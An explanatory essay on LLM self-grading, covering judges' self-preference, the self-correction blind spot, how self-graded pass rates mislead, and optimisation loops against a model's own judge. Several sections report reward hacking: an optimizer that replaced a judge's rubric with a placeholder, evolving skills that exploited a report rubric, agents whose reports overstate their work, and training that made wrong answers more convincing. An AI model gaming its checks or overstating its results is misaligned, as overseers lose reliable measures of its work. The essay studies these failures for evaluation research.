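GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot than other models'. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared it with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5 times as likely to approve its own failure as Claude Sonnet's, 7 times as likely as GPT-oss-120B's and 12 times as likely as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison rests on just over 200 tests, and the 95% interval for the Qwen figure runs from 6 to 39. Failures on the same test can still differ in how easy they are to spot, since one program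 may break on a single unusual input while another is plainly wrong. Even so, this difference alone probably does not explain a gap this large.

The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but Pombal and colleagues call only two statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 comes from 7 wrong approvals among 32 failures, and its interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. On IFEval, the researchers also found considerably more self-preference in side-by-side comparisons than in yes/no verdicts or numerical scores.

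Pombal and colleagues then turned to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. Many of the criteria are matters of opinion that no program can check, so the reference was a majority vote of five models, one from each family. The researchers subtracted each judge's general leniency and measured how far the judge still raised or lowered each model's score. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, the largest effect, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. These figures measure departures from other models' opinions, which may be wrong.

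Several judges did not favour themselves. On HealthBench, both Llama 4 models and Claude Haiku were stricter with their own failures than with other models', with ratios clearly below 1 (0.80, 0.71 and 0.90). Five of the twelve judges lowered their own scores, although for Llama 4 Maverick the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Given these five exceptions, I would be wary of treating self-favouring as a general rule, though Pombal and colleagues describe a clear pattern of judges raising their own scores.

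### Recognition, familiarity and shared competence

Judges may favour their own answers because they recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this with news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Chen and colleagues report that, in this study, the better a judge was at identifying its own output, the more strongly it preferred that output.

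Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked nine open models whether each output was their own. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. On HealthBench, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78, so judges barely favoured the outputs they recognised but were strict with those they did not. On IFEval, the difference was small and could be due to chance.

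These results do not show that recognition causes the preference. A judge may say an answer is its own because the answer looks good, and approve it for the same reason. GPT-oss-120B was also more lenient with failed code from GPT-5, a related model, than with its own (a ratio of 8.95 against 5.97). Recognition could explain this only if GPT-oss-120B mistook GPT-5's code for its own. It seems more likely that the two models write similar code, or that GPT-5's errors are harder to spot.

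Familiarity is a simpler possibility, since it does not require a judge to know who wrote anything. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed it in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* and measured it by perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a model. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the text before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

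perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge that gives higher scores to predictable text would favour its own answers and any others that read like them.

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the bias should vanish among outputs of similar perplexity. Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs into quarters by perplexity, separately for each judge. In the least surprising quarter, the ratio was still 1.48 on the programming problems, but only 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Figures for the other quarters are unreliable because they contained few of the judges' own outputs. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the programming result, but a single usable quarter is limited evidence.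 Length also mattered on the programming problems, where the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check.

The remaining explanation is that a model needs much the same competence to judge an answer as to produce one. A model that cannot solve a problem has little basis for rejecting a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues found that models that did better at a task also tended to be better at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in general knowledge and 0.90 in programming. The refund judge's misreading of "30 days" is a failure of this kind, because a judge can make that mistake without recognising the answer as its own or finding it familiar.

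If a judge goes wrong because it has not worked out the answer, more reasoning before the verdict should help. It did in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where models trained to reason at length were the least likely to favour their own wrong answers. Later results are less encouraging. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference for some models and increased it for others, including several Qwen models. When Pombal and colleagues specified a reasoning effort for Claude Sonnet on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. More reasoning can therefore make a judge better at finding errors overall while helping least with errors in its own answers.

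### Votes for other models' wrong answers

To separate favouritism from lack of competence, Roytburg and colleagues added a control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer anyway. For the same question, they then found an answer from a third model that was also worse than the reference, and had the judge compare those two. The difference is

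Δ = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for the third model's worse answer).

The judge wrote neither answer in the second comparison, so self-preference cannot affect that vote. If the judge is merely confused by the question, the two probabilities should be about equal. Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of evaluations.

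Subtracting the control removed most of the apparent favouritism. It reduced ILSP by 89.6% on average across the experiments, leaving 10.4% that authorship might explain. The abstract could be read as saying that 89.6% survived, but the paper's introduction and conclusion make clear that this is the part the control accounts for.

The reductions also varied widely around this average. Some exceeded 100%, because the judge voted for other models' worse answers more often than for its own. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had a reduction of 122% on reading comprehension. Gemma 2 9B had a reduction of only 57% on questions about truthfulness, and still voted for its own worse answers 12 percentage points more often than for other models'. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias.

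Larger models often kept more of their favouritism. On the knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, a difference of 19 points. That figure comes from only 50 questions, but Llama 3.3 70B had a similar gap of 23 points. GPT-5's results on code that failed the same tests also fit this pattern, so an average from older, mostly smaller models may understate the favouritism of stronger ones.

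The control reversed the result on news summaries, the material Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than for their own. But some of those summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 decided which summaries counted as inferior. A summary can be worse than the reference and still better than GPT-3.5's, so this is weak evidence that the judges were biased against their own summaries. The objection applies less to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where an answer is either right or wrong.

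The control changes the likely explanation for the unearned votes, but it does not remove them. Before the subtraction, the judges in these experiments (leaving out the news summaries) gave their own worse answers an average probability of 15% to 68%. A shop that lets its assistant grade itself is affected by all those votes, whether they come from favouritism or confusion, because every decision being graded is the assistant's own.

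Removing a judge's favouritism might reduce its bias only slightly. If the average result applied to the judge in the earlier worked example, removing its favouritism completely would lower ILSP by about a tenth, from 0.4 to 0.36. The unearned credit would then be 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144, and the bias would fall from 0.10 to 0.084. Hiding who wrote an answer could remove the part of the bias that depends on the judge recognising its own work, but it would not correct the refund judge's error about when the 30 days begin.

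### Errors in a user's text and in the model's own

Most of these judges read an answer as text someone gave them. A model that checks its work within the same conversation reads it as something it has already said, and this seems to cause a separate problem. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) calls this problem the self-correction blind spot.

Tsui planted the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model could continue from there. The measure compares how often the model still reached the correct answer:

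blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | same error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference, because the errors are the same. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length, on tasks from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

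The models often needed little prompting to use what they knew. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which seldom include corrected mistakes. In four common collections of such examples, the median number of words like "wait" or "however" was zero, while in two large collections written by reasoning models it was 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. Current models that reason before they answer have probably seen many such corrections, so their blind spot may be smaller than 64.5%.

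The experiment also differs from self-grading, in which a judge is told to assess the work. Nobody asked the models to check anything, so they could carry on from the error.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) builds on this result by moving the review to a separate session, where the model receives the work as outside input. The paper hypothesises that this removes the trigger for the blind spot but does not measure the blind spot directly.

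Tsui found a much smaller benefit for models' own errors. When models saw their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Planted errors are often ones the model would not have made, so it can correct them once something prompts it to look. Its own errors may come from a misunderstanding it still has when it sees them again.

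## Why a self-graded score cannot show that a fix worked

A judge that approves many of its own errors gives scores that are too high. The shop's manager can still use those scores to compare the new instructions with the old ones, as long as the judge overrates both equally. But a fix can change the judge's errors, and the score can then rise without any improvement in the work.

### What makes up a pass rate

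Suppose the shop replaces its score from 1 to 10 with a verdict, so the judge either approves or rejects each refund decision. Let q be the true success rate, the share of decisions that are correct under the policy. The true approval rate, s, is the share of correct decisions that the judge approves, and f, as before, is the share of wrong ones that it approves. Correct decisions then contribute s·q to the pass rate, and wrong ones contribute f·(1 − q):

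pass rate = s·q + f·(1 − q) = f + (s − f)·q.

If a fix changes q but not s or f, then

change in pass rate = (s − f) × change in q.

With s at 0.95 and f at 0.50, a real improvement of 10 points raises the pass rate by 4.5 points. The judge understates the gain but gets its direction right, as it will whenever s is greater than f. This is the best argument for self-grading, since even a poor judge can rank two versions correctly. Anyone who has measured s and f can also calculate q from the pass rate. If s and f are equal, the pass rate doesn't change with quality, and if f is greater than s, it falls as the work improves.

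When all three quantities change, with 0 marking the values before the fix and 1 those after it,

change in pass rate = (s₁ − f₁)(q₁ − q₀) + q₀(s₁ − s₀) + (1 − q₀)(f₁ − f₀).

Only the first term reflects a change in the work, while the other two reflect changes in how the judge treats correct and wrong decisions. The same arithmetic applies to a score from 1 to 10, with the average scores for correct and wrong decisions in place of s and f. If 40% of decisions are correct throughout and those always average 9.0, a rise from 6.3 to 7.8 in the average for wrong decisions would alone raise the shop's score from 7.4 to 8.3.

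### The refund assistant in numbers

With the new instructions about tone, the assistant still decides 40% of its requests correctly, and the judge still approves 95% of those correct decisions. But the judge now approves 75% of the wrong decisions, up from 50%, because the wrong refusals are polite and well explained.

| | True success rate (q) | s | f | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 40% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 68% |
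| New instructions, work unchanged | 40% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 83% |
| New instructions, work slightly worse | 35% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 82% |
| New instructions, real improvement, judge's errors unchanged | 73% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 83% |

The pass rate rises by 15 points even though the assistant has not improved. If the longer explanations also confuse the assistant and its true success rate falls to 35%, the pass rate still rises to 82%. The decline lowers the pass rate by only one point because the judge now approves wrong decisions almost as often as correct ones. With f at 0.75, an assistant that decided every request wrongly would have a pass rate of 75%, higher than the pass rate under the old instructions.

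A manager who assumed that the judge's errors had stayed the same would read the 83% as a rise in true success from 40% to 73%. But the manager could not tell from the pass rate whether true success had changed at all, because the pass rate depends on three unknown numbers. Grading ten thousand conversations instead of a hundred would only make the 83% more precise. From the starting values, one extra point of leniency (f) adds 0.6 points to the pass rate, while one extra point of true success adds 0.45.

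These figures are invented, but Pombal and colleagues found a false approval rate slightly above 0.75 for Llama 4 Maverick when it graded its own code.

### How a fix changes the judge's errors

The false approval rate depends on the wrong answers as well as on the judge. For instance, GPT-5 approved its own failed code far more often than failed code from other models. A fix changes the answers and may also change the judge, so the false approval rate may change too.

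In a self-grading system, a fix to the assistant often changes the judge too. If the judge is a copy of the assistant's model and developers retrain that model, the old version graded the old work and the new version grades the new work. Changing the instructions has the same effect when the judge and the assistant load the same page. The refund judge would then be told that a good reply apologizes and explains patiently, and would probably start scoring such replies higher. The 68% and the 83% would come from two different judges, and the second may be more lenient.

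The fix can also make wrong answers more persuasive to a judge that has not changed. A judge might check the dates after reading an abrupt refusal, but it has less reason to if the refusal is sympathetic and cites the policy. Wahi saw judges of code overvalue idiomatic names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and underweight defects that require working out what the code will do when it runs. A fix that improved only the comments would raise such a judge's scores for faulty code. Wen and colleagues' 2025 study of training on human feedback suggests that human judges can be misled in the same way.

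*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and revises its own skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load for a type of task. As the skills evolved, they came to exploit the rubric for written reports, and an independent judge exposed this. After a repair to the rubric's checks, another judge preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner. The same process produced both the gaming and the apparent improvement, and the original rubric score could not have distinguished between them.

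In the refund example, one misreading also affects the diagnosis, the fix and the criteria. The assistant misreads the 30 days, so it treats its refusals as correct and faults only their tone. The judge shares the misreading and applies the same standard for a good refusal, so the politer refusals meet its criteria better than the old ones did.

Wahi separates diagnosis from the writing of fixes because a single model may invent an explanation to justify an edit it was already likely to make. The separation helps prevent this, but it helps less when both models share a misreading. His own system had a related failure even with human labels. The software that loaded the labels reversed some of the reviewers' decisions, and the optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to agree with a wrong one. The reversed labels set both the target of the fix and the standard for judging it, so deleting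 a correct rule counted as progress.

The false approval rate, f, can rise from 0.50 to 0.75 whether a fix brings a large improvement or none. Out of 100 decisions under the old instructions, 60 are wrong, and the judge catches 30 of them. If a fix corrects 20 of those 30, true success rises from 40% to 60%. The judge still approves the 30 errors it missed before, out of the 40 that remain, so f again rises to 0.75. The pass rate rises 19 points to 87%, close to the real gain of 20 points.

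### Keeping a frozen copy of the old judge

Developers can keep the fix from altering the judge by saving a copy of the old model with its old instructions and using it to grade both versions. This is worth doing, but the saved judge can still approve more wrong refusals if the fix makes them more courteous. It also keeps any misunderstanding it had at the start.

An old version of a model also belongs to the same family as the new one. Pombal and colleagues found that judges graded their own failures leniently, and showed a similar pattern with the failures of other models in their family.

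Freezing the judge can even lead a shop to reject the right fix. Suppose the 30 wrong decisions that the judge approved were all refusals based on the order date. An employee corrects the instructions to "30 days from delivery", and the assistant now gets those 30 cases right, so true success rises from 40% to 70%. But the frozen judge still counts from the order date, so it rejects all 30 new refunds. It still approves 38 of the other 40 correct decisions and rejects the 30 remaining errors, so the pass rate falls from 68% to 38%.

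So a real gain of 30 points appears as a loss of 30, and the shop would discard the correction under its acceptance rule. Giving the frozen judge the corrected policy would solve this, but someone would first have to find the mistake without the judge's help.

### Outside tests of instructions that models write for themselves

Agents already write instructions for other copies of themselves to use later. Researchers have measured the effect with tests outside the agents' control and found that this kind of fix often fails to help. The agents were not asked to grade their own instructions, so we can't tell from these studies how far off a self-graded score would have been.

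*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and office work. Fixed programs checked whether each attempt passed. In the self-written condition, an agent studied the task in one session and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. The researchers compared these attempts with others that used either no skills or curated skills, which contributors had drawn from public repositories or their own experience.

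| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents passed fewer tasks with their own skills than with none, by 8.1 to 11.5 points, although good instructions could clearly help them. One self-written skill led to an error like the refund assistant's. The task required the mass of a scanned object, and the skill included a warning that the coordinates were in millimetres and a conversion by a factor of 1,000. In both attempts, the agent ran the skill's script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude, though every other step was correct. Ten days later, the maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes the example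 less clear-cut.

The size of the losses is also less certain than the lack of benefit. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned its skills, and an unopened file is very unlikely to lower a score by 11 points. The audit favoured extreme cases, so this may not be typical, but it suggests that something besides bad instructions contributed. If the calculation counted the few missing runs as failures, they could account for about one point of the loss for Claude and Codex and three for Gemini. Claude also sometimes used up the run writing skills before it had produced a solution. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier round of the same benchmark in which self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points on average.

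The clearest success for a self-written skill came in a web-design task, where Claude's skill listed the faulty components and every identifier that the test would check. The attempt passed only because the skill was in effect an answer key for that task, so it had little value for the next one.

Coding agents also describe a code repository in a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which later sessions load before starting work. Major developers recommend these files, and several provide a command that has the agent write one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents with and without such files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 from a new set, CtxBench. They used software tests to judge whether each task succeeded.

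The model-written files lowered success rates by an average of 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, but neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37). The files also raised costs by 20% and 23%. On CtxBench, files written by the repositories' own developers did significantly better than the models' files (p = 0.038), although their advantage over no file could be due to chance.

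These agents followed their instructions, unlike many of the agents in the skills audit. They explored more of the repository and ran more tests, yet solved no more tasks. A judge given only the records of their work could easily and wrongly score the extra exploration and testing as an improvement.

CtxBench still involves some model judgement, because GPT-5.2, one of the models under evaluation, drafted its task descriptions and many of its tests. The researchers confirmed that the new tests failed on the original code and passed with the developers' solution, then reviewed them by hand. Any remaining bias towards GPT-5.2 would probably affect its results with and without the file about equally.

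Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with Claude Code and Codex in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Different ways of supplying context files had no measurable effect on correctness, and statistical tests put any effect below 10 to 15 points, which still leaves room for a useful gain. The reasons the agents failed are more informative. They struggled to design features and connect code correctly, rather than lacking facts about the repository. If that holds more widely, a file of repository facts addresses the wrong problem, as politer refusals do.

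### When the model also writes the test

Self-grading can affect a comparison before judging begins, through the choice of test cases. If the refund assistant invents the test conversations, the q in the formula is its success rate on those conversations, not on real customers' requests. Even a perfect judge, with s at 1 and f at 0, would measure success on the wrong cases. For example, an assistant that counts the 30 days from the order date may not invent a customer whose parcel arrived late.

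*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models favour themselves when they write the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text scored the translations. On average, each model ranked first on its own benchmark. Claude's translations had an average rank of 1.12 on its own benchmark, where 1 is best, but 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT's.

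To isolate the effect of writing the test, Xu and colleagues used an independent translation metric for the scoring. The models still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on their own texts. When they also did the scoring, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. Most of GPT's advantage came from the texts, while most of Claude's appeared when it also did the scoring.

The texts gave the model that wrote them an advantage, partly because each model repeated its own patterns even though the prompt asked for varied topics and styles. Gemini repeated itself heavily in 22% of its texts, and each model translated its own repetitive texts better than rival models did. Selecting more varied texts reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

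The choice of languages explains some of this effect. Xu and colleagues chose languages with little training text because the models are almost equally good in widely used ones. The effect disappeared for Gemini on Kurdish, the best resourced of the four. They also had no independent ground truth for these comparisons, so they used the other two models' rankings instead. A smaller check on open-ended chat questions found the same kind of bias.

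This bias would distort a comparison between models more than a comparison between two versions of one assistant. If both versions are tested on the same model-written cases, an advantage common to both cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if the assistant writes new cases after the fix, since these may suit the new version. Repeating the test also won't reveal an error that none of the cases can trigger.

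### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

The same problem affects Anthropic's "R&D Automation Index", where more is at stake than refunds. The index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models carry out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, Claude "leads": it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it at AL5.

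Anthropic derived these levels from internal records, including Slack messages, and says in its post that its models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company named two difficulties with such measurements: the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

The pass-rate formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters if q is the share of work that Claude really leads and f is the share of other work that the raters wrongly label as led by Claude. If q had stayed at 1%, f would have had to be about 25% to produce a reading of 26%. In February, f must have been almost zero, since the total was below 1%. Such a large rise in f is unlikely, so the increase in work led by Claude is probably real, though its size is less certain. If the raters recognise all the work that Claude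 leads but f is 10%, the true share is about 18%.

The records may also have changed. As agents do more of the work, they probably write more of the messages and summaries that describe it. Agents' reports often overstate what they did. If so, even a rater that hasn't changed since February would be reading more favourable evidence.

Outside access would help to settle this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already examined a related question. At Anthropic's invitation, its researchers reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating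 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR's finding supports the view that AI development at Anthropic has changed substantially, but it concerns speed, not the share of work that Claude leads, so it does not verify the 26% figure. Other researchers will also find it hard to verify. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had redacted much of the report, partly to avoid giving others a guide to going faster.

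## What happens when a system is optimised against its own judge

The shop's manager compared two sets of instructions once, but a self-improving system usually runs a loop. It writes several candidate fixes, keeps the one that scores best and starts the next round from there. A judge's errors do more harm in a loop than in a single comparison, because the best-scoring candidate may be a real improvement or a version the judge wrongly approved, and the next round builds on it either way.

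### How repetition selects for the judge's errors

Suppose the refund assistant writes 20 versions of its instructions every night, and the shop keeps the one with the highest score. In the simplest model, each score is the version's true success rate plus an error by the judge, and the two vary independently. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that if both follow a normal distribution, then on average

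true lead = score lead × Var(true rate) / (Var(true rate) + Var(error)).

A lead is the distance above the average version, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 3 points for the true rates and 6 for the judge's errors, the fraction is 9/(9 + 36), or one fifth. A version that scores 10 points above average is only about 2 points better than average, and the other 8 points come from the judge's error in its favour.

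The next round starts from the winning version. If that version won because the judge overrates long apologies, every new version inherits them, and those with even longer apologies have an advantage again. Errors in the other direction don't build up in the same way, because the shop discards the versions the judge underrates.

Goodhart's law describes this problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the simple model above, picking the highest score still improves the assistant, though by much less than the score implies. Quality falls only if there is some further effect, for example if changes that raise the judge's score also make the work worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage in which the score rises while true quality falls.

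Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured when that stage begins. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use the scores from these models to train a language model or to choose among its answers. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model replaced the human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as imperfect proxies for it. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

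The true reward, as measured by the large model, rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise. For the method that keeps the best of n answers, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the original model's (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β depend on the proxy. The true reward peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β the whole gain has disappeared. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it still held in a later test with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed higher true rewards.

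The proxies in this experiment were separate from the model they scored, so overoptimisation does not require self-grading. The "true" reward also came from a model. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but it measured quality by GPT-4's judgements.

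### Failures in a working loop

Wahi reports that in an early prototype of such a loop, a judge rated code repositories from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned loose prose without any of the expected rating fields. The program that read its output hit an error and recorded a 3 for every quality without issuing a warning. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop selected the instructions without a rubric, and only a human audit caught the problem.

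A constant rating can beat a real judge on this measure because most reference ratings lie near the middle. If reviewers rate four repositories 2, 3, 3 and 4, a judge that gives them 4, 4, 4 and 3 is off by 1.25 points on average. Rating them all 3 reduces the error to 0.5, but gives the best repository the same rating as the worst.

In another failure, reversed labels led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. The software that loaded the human reviewers' decisions labelled a clause compliant whenever a particular string was missing from its record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The agent correctly flagged one agreement for lacking tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. The wrong label made this look like a false alarm, so the optimizer removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

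In a third case, the labels and software worked as intended, but the optimizer exploited the heavy weight the judge gave to certain standard terms when comparing the agent's explanations with a reviewer's. The optimizer told the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. In another case, access to stored answers inflated a score from 68.1% to 100%.

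Ordinary software caused two of these failures. The program that recorded a 3 and the one that loaded the labels both followed fixed rules, so each repeated its mistake in every round. Wahi's other examples include a scoring program that crashed when correct answers arrived as a list instead of a single record, and another that marked correct extracts as wrong because they left out too many of the reference's words. Replacing a judge with fixed rules therefore doesn't protect a loop if the rules measure the wrong thing. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang in which agents repeatedly optimised code using the results of running it. In 73.8% of the optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the measured metric improved without any gain on the real task.

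Wahi is the sole author of his report, and all his models come from one family. His test suites contain 9 to 100 cases, mostly fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from a single run. He came across the failures while doing other work, so his list can't show how common each one is. The systems are private, so nobody else can reproduce the numbers.

These limits matter more for some of his cases than for others. No large sample is needed to see that the gutted instructions had lost their rubric. The jump from 23.1% to 80.0% is less secure. Every compliance suite has fewer than 20 cases, so 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. Unless Wahi pooled several suites, the two percentages cover different numbers of cases. He also gives no figures for the agent's unchanged precision.

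### Repeated self-refinement

Controlled experiments have tracked the same gap over successive rounds of revision. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate text, then criticise and revise their translations over ten rounds. A model kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher than the old one. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with points deducted for each error. They measured self-bias as the model's score minus the true score, which they estimated mainly with an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference translation.

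The models scored their own translations higher from round to round, but the translations did not improve. In a check by one human rater on Yoruba-to-English translations, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. In one example, the source described mice that no longer had diabetes. In its second revision, GPT-4 translated this as "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 gave this revision a perfect 0, while the human rater gave it −11, the same score as the first draft.

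Part of the growth in bias comes from the rule for keeping revisions, which never let a model's recorded score fall, so even random errors would have pushed the score upwards. Xu and colleagues also tested selection without revision, by having three smaller models generate candidate translations and each pick the one it rated highest. As the number of candidates increased from 1 to 32, LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.8 to 20.9 points, and the other two models' bias also increased.

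Self-refinement did make the translations more fluent. It also helped on a task that required using about 30 given words in one text, where GPT-3.5's rate of complete answers rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round, then stalled. The model may have been able to use its own criticism on this task because a missing word is easy to spot. When an outside system with access to a reference translation identified the models' errors, the translations improved steadily, much as answers had in Self-Refine's mathematics test.

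In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had one model act as both author and judge, revising each of 23 college application essays five times. Three human annotators scored each version using the judge's rubric, without seeing the other versions. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the humans', and the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the later human scores improved. This is reward hacking, in which a system gains reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, and it happened without any change to the model's weights.

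The inflation depended on what the judge had read. A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to those from humans. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The shop's judge is a fresh copy, which should limit this inflation.

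### Training on the model's own verdicts

A fresh judge may offer less protection once a model has trained on its own approvals. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models solve school mathematics problems and judge their own answers without a reference. The models then trained to prefer answers they had approved to those they had rejected. A separate check, which the models never saw, compared each final answer with the correct one. Zhou deliberately used an answer format that suppressed reasoning and kept accuracy low.

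For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% over two rounds, while accuracy stayed between 20% and 21%. In one run, the share of wrong answers the judge approved rose from 65% to 91%, but the share of correct answers it approved hardly changed. Since about four in five answers were wrong, the extra false approvals explain about 20 points of the 22-point rise in the pass rate.

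Zhou also tested whether training had changed the judge or the answers. On 128 problems, the original judge, frozen before training, approved 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. A control run used the same data and training method but rewarded correct answers. Its accuracy rose by three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

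The largest possible gap depends on accuracy. Subtracting the accuracy, q, from the earlier formula for the pass rate gives

pass rate − q = f(1 − q) − (1 − s)q,

which can't exceed 1 − q, the share of wrong answers. Zhou's results stay within that limit.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
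| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4B model, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4B model, factual questions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

The 74-point gap is thus close to a worst case that Zhou deliberately set up, and a system that is usually right has much less room to inflate its score. But a judge can still miss many errors when the gap is small. With reasoning allowed, the judge still approved 54% of the wrong answers after training.

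A stronger judge does not rule out the problem either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, with enough training, Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that misled judges as capable as GPT-4.1.

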